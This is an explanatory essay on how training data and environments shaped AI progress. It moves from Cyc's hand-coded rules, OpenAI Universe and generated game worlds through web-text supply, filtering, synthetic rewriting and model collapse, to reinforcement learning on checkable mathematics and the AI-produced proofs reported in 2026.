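Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff found facts to write down. The staff looked for places in ordinary text where the author relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" becomes "roof", it refers to the barn. A staff member would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that still usually holds, such as that animals have heads. They would also add related facts, such as that an animal normally has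 one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it. The staff member translated each fact into formal logic, with help from software that flagged conflicts with existing entries. Conflicting statements often held in different contexts, such as different years, and someone had to separate them.

The program answered questions by chaining such rules together. To conclude that a person watching their daughter's first step is smiling, it needs six of them:

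- a daughter is one of a person's children
- people love their children
- a first step is a significant accomplishment
- someone who sees an event knows who did what
- people are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant
- people smile when something makes them happy

By 1995 Cyc had taken about 100 person-years and produced about a million rules. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and had tens of millions. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million. On these figures each rule cost about $7 and took about eight minutes, and the staff wrote about 10,000 rules per person-year in the first decade and 15,000 after that. The price of a rule was therefore never the obstacle, but the number of rules that seemed necessary kept growing. WIRED's *CYC-O*, a 1990s interview with Lenat, reports that his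 estimate had risen from one million to two million and then four million. He expected to add another 20 to 40 million items over the next decade, and said his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are".

More staff wouldn't have helped Cyc much. When Cycorp, the company that took it over, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. ImageNet could use 49,000 people because each label was independent of the others, but each new rule in Cyc had to fit with the existing ones, which kept the project at around 50 people.

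Even the finished rules were hard to use. The team had chosen a logic expressive enough to represent what one person believes another wants, and no known method reasons quickly in such a logic. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and around 2013 the team switched it off. Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners for narrow kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. It had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another specialised reasoner. Cyc therefore transferred poorly to new fields, which could require people to write both new rules and new reasoners by hand.

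The same approach could work in a narrow field. In 2002 Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, began a test in which Cycorp and two other groups encoded 70 pages of chemistry for the exams that American pupils take for college credit. The systems did about as well as people, at a cost of $10,000 a page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* reports that the cost later fell to $100 a page. Vulcan could supply the chemistry pages it wanted encoded, and more effort made the encoding cheaper, but nobody could give Lenat a set of pages that contained common sense.

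The company declared Cyc ready for commercial work in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Lenat had predicted that machines would take over the learning in the mid-1990s, but they never did. In 2023 software sped up the work, but people still checked every rule by hand. Liu concludes that Cyc shows no evidence of general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

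Cyc still has defenders. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done", whatever one thinks of Lenat's method. Earlier in 2023, he and Lenat had pointed out that Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of every fact, while ChatGPT invented references. It had also answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. They wanted to combine the two kinds of system. Current models no longer get questions like the one about Romeo wrong. The point about traceable reasons still has some force, but it concerns reliability and gives no reason to think that another 2,000 person-years would have made Cyc general.

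Of the three cases, Cyc best supports the difficulty view. A capable team spent four decades listing what a mind needs to know, and both the length of the list and the kind of thing on it turned out to be wrong, much as Ngo later warned about lists of training tasks. But this does not show that common sense was out of reach. In 1995 Lenat discussed the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where the reader must work out who "they" are. He wrote that statistics on which words occur together could not settle such questions. Language models that learned by predicting text now settle them routinely. Ordinary writing did contain the knowledge, in a form that a person could not hope to extract but a suitable learning system could. Lenat had deliberately built a system that did not learn this way, so his failure supports the learning-method view at least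 as much as the difficulty view.

### OpenAI Universe

In 2016 OpenAI, then a year old, tried to do for action what ImageNet had done for vision. Its *Universe* (2016) was meant to train one agent on so many games, websites and applications that it could use its experience to master unfamiliar ones quickly. The announcement cited ImageNet's falling error rates as the model to follow. Jack Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, the newsletter he wrote while working at OpenAI, argued that environments and computing power had replaced fixed datasets as the strategic resources in AI. His argument was close to the effort view and came four years before Ngo's post.

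Universe ran each program on a remote desktop, sent the agent the picture on the screen, and accepted mouse movements and key presses. OpenAI could therefore turn almost any software that a person can use into an environment without access to its code. The first release had more than 1,000 environments, including 1,000 small Flash browser games, a set of Atari games and 80 simple browser tasks, from clicking a given button to answering a message in a mock email program. OpenAI had looked through 30,000 Flash games and estimated that ten times as many existed. It had also obtained permission to use commercial games from companies including Electronic Arts and Valve.

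Only 100 of Universe's Flash games came with a reward, because each game stored its score differently and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read the number off the screen. The agent also had to act in real time and cope with network delays. Still, the first results were respectable. An agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while human players scored −11 at the same speed. Agents also learned several racing games.

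The project ended about a year later. The notice on OpenAI's *Universe* code page directs users to *Gym Retro*, a collection of about 1,000 classic games that run in emulators, where software can read the score directly from memory. In 2018 OpenAI used Gym Retro for a contest with a much less ambitious goal than Universe's, which was transfer to unseen levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Irpan had heard that Universe was "too difficult to solve, so not much got done".

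Karpathy, who had worked on Universe agents that operated web pages, said the project was "way too early" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He explained that an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never reaches a reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

Suppose a browser task takes five correct actions in a row, and a random agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. It will succeed on average once in 10 billion attempts, which would take 32 copies about ten years, with each taking five actions a second. In the same environment with the same grader, an agent that can read the instructions and knows what a "Reply" button does might choose correctly half the time at each step. It would then succeed once in 32 attempts, or about once a second across the 32 copies.

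Karpathy was speaking with hindsight, but OpenAI had seen a small example of this in 2016. On some browser tasks, reinforcement learning failed because the agent never found the reward, but the agent could solve the same tasks after first imitating recordings of people doing them. By 2025, Karpathy said, developers were training computer-using agents on top of large language models, which already have the knowledge that the Universe agents lacked.

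So OpenAI had specified a useful kind of environment, but its learner could not use it. Anyone who judged Universe by its results in 2017 would have wrongly blamed the environments. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that a focused push can get well ahead of the groundwork, as the Atari and Universe work did, but may then stall, whereas progress tends to come quickly once the groundwork exists. If he is right, money for environments is partly wasted when it is spent too soon, which is a problem for the simplest version of the effort view.

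### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind instead had a program generate the games. Its XLand was a simulated three-dimensional space in which software produced both the landscape and the rules of games for one or more players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how agents trained there by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. The researchers trained them in generations, each of which first learned from the best agent of the previous one. Because the simulator kept track of every object, it could score any game the software invented, so XLand avoided Universe's trouble with scores.

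The researchers then tested the agents on games they had kept out of training. The agents were broadly competent and failed completely on only a small share of the games, which a human could not have completed either. Irpan had written in 2018 that training on a wide range of environments should in principle fix the narrowness of game-playing agents, and within XLand it largely did. But the unseen games shared their physics, controls and types of goal with the training games. The results therefore show transfer across one large family of tasks, but don't show whether an XLand agent would learn to use a spreadsheet any faster than an untrained one.

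Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, removes the limit of a single simulator. It is a neural network that generates a world frame by frame from a written description, and a user or an agent can move through that world for a few minutes before it loses consistency. This makes varied worlds very easy to produce, but grading is a problem again. In XLand, the grader could look up whether one object was touching another. Genie 3 generates only pictures, so another model has to judge from them whether the agent reached its goal.

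DeepMind has used these worlds to test its game-playing agent SIMA. The second version, from November 2025, is built on the company's Gemini language model and can follow instructions in games it was not trained on. Like the builders of computer-using agents, DeepMind thus started with a language model and added the environments afterwards. Developers of robot simulators also use generated worlds, because a robot needs practice in more places than anyone could build by hand. OpenAI archived Gym Retro on 29 May 2026.

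## Web text: data that nobody had to build for the purpose

The language models behind today's computer-using and game-playing agents learned what a "Reply" button or a ladder is for by training on text that people wrote to sell things, argue, teach and keep in touch. Much of that text is free to download from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

The archive was huge, and nobody had to label it. ImageNet's 49,000 workers had labelled about 15 million pictures. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token averages about 0.8 of an English word). Each token serves as a label for the text before it, so Llama 3 had about a million times as many labelled examples as ImageNet, and far more language than any child hears.

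*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022, revised 2024) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write text on this scale. If ten million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would write 70 trillion words in a year, roughly as much as Common Crawl holds. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. It is hard to imagine anyone paying that in 2019, when nobody knew what the dataset would be worth.

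### Whether text can teach physics

GPT-3's success with web text had made Ngo less sure that the environment mattered so much. In 2022 greghb was still doubtful. He granted that plain text might be enough in the limit, but thought this limit "might really be more text than can fit on earth". He suspected that GPT-3 was not learning any physics, though he said this was only his impression from reading its output.

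Within months, Google answered part of the question with Minerva, a general language model that it trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, using the same next-word prediction. Minerva correctly answered nearly a third of about 200 undergraduate problems in physics and other quantitative subjects. The next year, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on Physics 2, an American college-credit exam, and OpenAI found that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining. In 2023 GPT-4 also got 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that are hard to answer even with a search engine. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, and the best models now get more than 90%.

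So existing text did contain enough to teach models a good deal of physics, and exams can show whether a model has learned it. The most recent scores are weaker evidence about ordinary text, because developers now also train on scientific exercises written by models. Eric Tramel, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, described one method in a Berkeley lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). One model reads a scientific passage and writes a hard question inspired by it. A second model works out an answer without seeing the passage. NVIDIA made nine million such examples in eight scientific and technical fields. Adding them as 4–8% of the training mix raised scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

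### How much text there is

Epoch AI first projected in 2022 that language models would use up high-quality text before 2026, and in 2024 it revised the date to about 2028. The calculation starts with Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives around 440 trillion tokens. Using a range for each figure instead of a single value, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

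Much of this is spam or otherwise useless. From earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of the web's deduplicated text without losing much performance. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, which they counted as multiplying the supply by up to five. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives 306 trillion. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

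For demand, they averaged two projections. One extended the historical growth of training datasets, which was about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. (Epoch AI has elsewhere put the growth at 3.7-fold, which would take a little over two.) The other projection started from computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, and a given amount of computing power goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

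D = √(20C/6).

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore need about 410 trillion tokens, and they expected somebody to attempt such a run in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% probability that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on how developers train their models. Many train a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times the recommended text per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and with 100 times, only until 2025.

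The forecasters revised their estimate of how much web text was usable, although the web had hardly grown between the two forecasts. In 2022 they counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than the curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that training on the same text a few times does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

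The forecast window has now begun, and the training sets that developers disclose are still well short of 300 trillion tokens. Among the published models that Tramel compares, Meta's Llama 4 Scout has the largest training set, at about 40 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, with models already training on datasets near that limit. The 300 trillion and 10 trillion estimates differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of usable text.

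Demand for text has also grown more slowly than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each main GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 pretraining operations to continue this trend, and OpenAI did not attempt it. The article attributes the pause to chips and economics, so the supply of text may last longer because of limits unrelated to text.

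Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025, however, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, saw "no walls in sight" after an unusually large improvement between versions. Both could be right if developers have found ways to get more out of the same internet.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

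### Throwing text away

Developers were filtering web pages long before anyone worried about running out of them. A typical pipeline removes pages that are in the wrong language, are repetitive or lack common words such as "the" and "with". A classifier, which is a small program trained to tell a sample of good pages from ordinary ones, then scores the rest, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. The public dataset DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens from an original 240 trillion.

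Filtering web text works at ordinary training budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 from scratch on 172 billion tokens. The versions trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than those trained on a random sample of the same web datasets.

It is less obvious why filtering with a classifier works. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford, found that training on the pages a classifier selects can produce a better model than training on the good sample the classifier learned from, even when that sample is large enough to train on by itself. They explain that the good sample also contains weak pages, which the classifier implicitly filters out too. They also found that small experiments can reliably estimate data quality by their measure, a modest success in measuring a dataset's value without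 training a full-sized model on it.

Filtering has a greater downside as text becomes scarce, because it discards part of a fixed supply. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, so a model would have to go through it nearly 50 times to see as many tokens as in one pass through the unfiltered text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions continued to give better results than the unfiltered text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave better results than every filtered version after enough training.

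They then deliberately made the data worse by adding extra pages with the words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. They expected even that version to catch up with more training. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" somewhere near "France", and a large enough model can learn from that without picking up the scrambled grammar.

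The title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods which use more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive could give better results than training on a standard filtered version once the training run reaches about 10^30 operations. That is 20 times the size of the run Epoch AI projected for 2028, so filtering is still worthwhile for now. They also warn that convincing falsehoods could do real damage, although they did not find large numbers of them in Common Crawl.

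### Reading the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text several times. In 2023 experiments that Epoch AI used for its estimate, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of each further pass shrinks after about four. Tramel puts the limit nearer two for mixture-of-experts models, the design behind most leading systems. These models send each token through only a few of their many parts, so each part is trained on only a fraction of the text and memorises it sooner.

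Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a developer could get from a fixed supply of text with unlimited computing power. The question is practical because, by their figures, the web grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. Using 200 million tokens, they first tried the usual remedies, more passes over the data and more parameters, but beyond a certain point each made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it was memorising its training text.

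Their first improvement was to strengthen weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. Larger models then did better again, and the loss on unseen text closely followed the formula

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 300 million parameters comes out at 3.60 and one with 1.4 billion at 3.47. No single model trained this way could get below 3.43, however large.

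Their second improvement brought the loss below that floor. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better together than the formula allows for a single model of any size. They then used larger models and more of them, extrapolated to infinitely many, and estimated a loss that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. A single small model trained to imitate eight of the models kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't require running them all afterwards.

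In a more practical test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method with all 73 billion.

Some researchers have gone further and changed what the model predicts. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reviews several of these attempts. Diffusion language models learn to fill in missing words in any order, so the same page can supply many training examples. Meet in the Middle, another method, trains one model to predict text forwards and another to predict it backwards, and encourages their predictions for each word to match.

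These results support the learning-method view, since the learner gets more from the same text. But a fivefold saving is tiny compared with the gap between how much a language model reads and how much a person reads, which Forethought estimates is at least 100,000-fold.

### Having models write the text

Microsoft made the first serious attempt to replace web text with text written by models. Its Phi-1 model of 2023 learned from about 7 billion tokens of machine-written textbooks and matched models ten times its size at writing programs. By 2024 the fourth model in the series used about 400 billion tokens of machine-written text, but Microsoft went back to mixing in web pages. Leading models need tens of trillions of tokens, and somebody has to decide what the textbooks should cover. Tramel calls the list of things a model should know "unbounded", as Lenat found with Cyc.

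A cheaper method is to have a small model reword existing web pages without changing their meaning, which leaves the choice of subject to whoever wrote the pages. For example, "Solar power supplied nearly a fifth of California's electricity in 2019" becomes "In 2019, close to 20% of California's electricity came from solar power." A model trained on the different wordings has to learn what they have in common instead of memorising one of them.

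Tramel collects several measurements of how much rewriting helps. In one, 85 billion rewritten tokens were worth about as much as 300 billion ordinary ones. In another, a project called BeyondWeb needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy that a standard web dataset gave with 180 billion. BeyondWeb used 14% as much computing power as ordinary training, including the power needed for rewriting. Because rephrasing a page is much easier than knowing what is on it, a rewriter with 3 billion parameters did the job as well as one with 8 billion.

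Tramel estimates that rewriting a billion tokens cost $14 to $35 on 2024 chips and between $0.75 and $3.70 on those of 2026. At the earlier price, a trillion tokens cost at most $35,000. (His employer sells the chips, and he labels the prices as estimates.)

The variety of rewritten text matters more than its volume. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 found that training on ten different rewrites of a text, once each, worked at least as well as training on one rewrite ten times. Text rewritten in a single style soon stops helping. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a way to delay this by training the rewriter itself, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that still improves the specific model being trained.

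Rewriting text improves its quality and produces more of it, but adds little coverage of new subjects, because if nobody has written down how to do a job, there is no page to rephrase.

### Models that learn from their own output

Training models on machine-written text can cause a problem known as model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. The later models lost the rare parts of the original text, and their output grew more and more alike.

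For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some rare fact. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. After ten rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%. Common facts survive much longer, so the average document can look fine even as the documents become less varied overall.

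In this example the original documents are discarded after the first round, which no sensible developer would do. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real text and added the machine-written text to it, the collapse did not occur. The rare fact then stays in the data for the next model to learn. Tramel reports a similar pattern from a study by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models. Training only on machine-written text did no better than training on ordinary web text. A mix of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster. Textbook-style text caused some degradation when it made up too much of the mix, but rephrased text did not.

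The reply works as long as developers can tell which text is human-written, and that is getting harder. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues note that this is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of the high-quality words in Common Crawl, and some of it ends up on the web. Developers can use older copies of Common Crawl, but these contain nothing recent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, collapse is still a risk in work such as strategic planning, where errors are hard to check and can build up from one generation of models to the next.

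### How much of the progress came from data

Forecasters usually divide progress in AI into growing computing power and "algorithmic progress", meaning anything else that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this algorithmic progress is really better data. He wrote that Alibaba's Qwen3 model performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, which is two years older, even though the two have almost the same design and training method. He attributed the difference to a larger dataset that was much closer to the skills people test, and compared the newer models to a child drilled for one exam since birth. He proposed testing this by training both old and new designs on both old and new data.

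Dwarkesh Patel and his collaborators ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch. The oldest pair was GPT-2's design and 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was OLMo 2's design and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered crawl. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the team scored every model on the same ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

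At a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, the newest data and design together would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest. The team measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Better data still gave the larger gain, but the separate factors shouldn't be treated as shares of a total.

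The budget was also very small, a hundred-millionth of what GPT-5's pretraining would have taken on the old trend. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully selected data, but Mohri and colleagues found that this benefit fades as models grow. Many design improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and a small run can't show their value. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and programs, did worse than those trained on the Reddit-based set, perhaps because the tests mainly measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. Patel's team didn't test synthetic text or work by paid experts.

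In contrast, MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, examined designs and found that two changes account for 91% of the efficiency gains at the largest scale it considered, 2 × 10^23 operations. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, was the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Both matter more as computing power grows. For example, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The gains that seem to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come mostly from the growing benefit of two old ones.

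FutureTech measured how well models predict text, while Patel measured how well they answer test questions. Data that prepares a model for tests can raise its scores without much effect on how well it predicts text, so both results could be right. The Chinchilla correction was also partly a decision about data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the new rule called for about 20, which developers could follow only because the text already existed.

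Anson Ho of Epoch AI was not convinced that the numbers support either explanation. Some studies tried to leave out models trained on synthetic text and still found very fast progress, which counts against the idea that data explains most of it. On the other hand, FutureTech's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so its main figure depends on an extrapolation across five powers of ten. Ho also notes that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data explains this more easily than designs whose value depends on scale.

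In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes tries to explain one drop in training costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the chips, and 8 for better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, and he says he wrote quickly and has never trained a language model. His broader list of improvements also includes methods that let models handle longer texts, and changes such as reinforcement learning that add new abilities but don't show up as savings.

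### Luck and engineering

The original stock of web text is poor evidence for the effort view, because nobody specified it and nobody could have afforded to commission it. Such text had existed for years before anyone knew that predicting it would teach a model to translate, program or do physics. greghb was right to call this lucky, and a field without such a stock can't count on the same luck.

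Developers' later work with the text fits the effort view much better. They expected to run short of text, worked on the problem, and found several remedies that each saved a good deal of text or computing power. Many came from routine trial and error with small models. Ryan Greenblatt has observed that AI systems could do much of this work, because it is mostly training models on different data and comparing the results.

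A narrower version of the difficulty view is still plausible, because developers directed all this effort at things they could measure. If the tests miss something that general intelligence requires, better filtering and rewriting may not supply it. Millidge himself took the need for so much targeted data as a sign that current models still lack the core learning ability that a general system must have, and he now expects general AI somewhat later than he did.

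## Mathematics and programming: answers that a machine can check

Until 2024, language models learned mathematics mostly by predicting other people's text, which contains finished solutions but few of the false starts that led to them. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, also learned from practice. It attempted mathematics and programming problems with known answers, writing out its reasoning at length, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published these scores but not the training problems or the details of the method.

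In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that worked. Its first version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary pretrained model and used no expert demonstrations. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran its code against tests. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and during training the model began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps without being programmed to. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first added a few thousand written examples to make the reasoning readable. It later disclosed that R1's reinforcement learning had used about 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems. This is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and most of the problems were of a kind already found in textbooks and contests.

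### How a grade changes the model

The model's attempts at a problem differ because it picks each word partly at random. From their scores, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the training program computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers, with a limit on the size of each step. DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimisation. Earlier methods needed a second network to estimate the model's expected score on each problem, but this one uses the group mean instead.

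Rare successes have the most influence. One success in 64 attempts has an advantage of +7.94, and each of the 63 failures has −0.13.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is useful only while the model passes it sometimes but not always. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted. Universe's agents were in that position, but a pretrained language model usually succeeds often enough to learn.

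Developers now routinely choose tasks of the right difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks the model never passes with tasks it passes 5% or 30% of the time, since the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves. Developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. DAPO, a method ByteDance published in 2025, discards any group of attempts at a task if all of them passed or all failed, then samples more until the batch is full. With this and other changes, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 50% on the AIME in half the training steps DeepSeek had needed to bring the same model to 47%.

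Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step is rewarded along with the rest if the solution still reaches the right answer. Matching a final answer also doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. Developers have dealt with proofs in two ways. One is to have a computer check every step, which Google DeepMind did by training AlphaProof in the programming language Lean. To get enough problems, DeepMind had a model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. In 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

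DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, instead writes its proofs in ordinary language. The company collected about 17,500 contest problems that ask for a proof and had experts score some attempts. It then trained a model to grade proofs and added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. The system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. So fourteen months after o1, the work that machines could check included proofs that needed a trained model to grade them.

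Programming went through a similar change. In 2024 OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the International Olympiad in Informatics, with extra training on code and a selection procedure its engineers had designed for the contest. It placed at the 49th percentile. The later o3, which had more reinforcement learning and no such procedure, scored above the gold-medal line on the same problems under the same limits. It had learned to write a slow, simple program to check the output of a fast one.

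### The proofs of 2026

Leading models had trouble with arithmetic in 2023 but nearly matched the best school-age math contestants in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Around the start of August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which, it said, the main result had not been improved for at least a decade. It had spent no more than about $2,000 in tokens on each, although Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not report how many failures there were.

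The first AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem followed in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Whether they could had been an open question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for cases that break a rule. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing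 power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

One of the papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along the edge of the strip that contains them. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Here the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

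OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based hundreds of results about how hard problems are to solve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced these results on 26 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal versions of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

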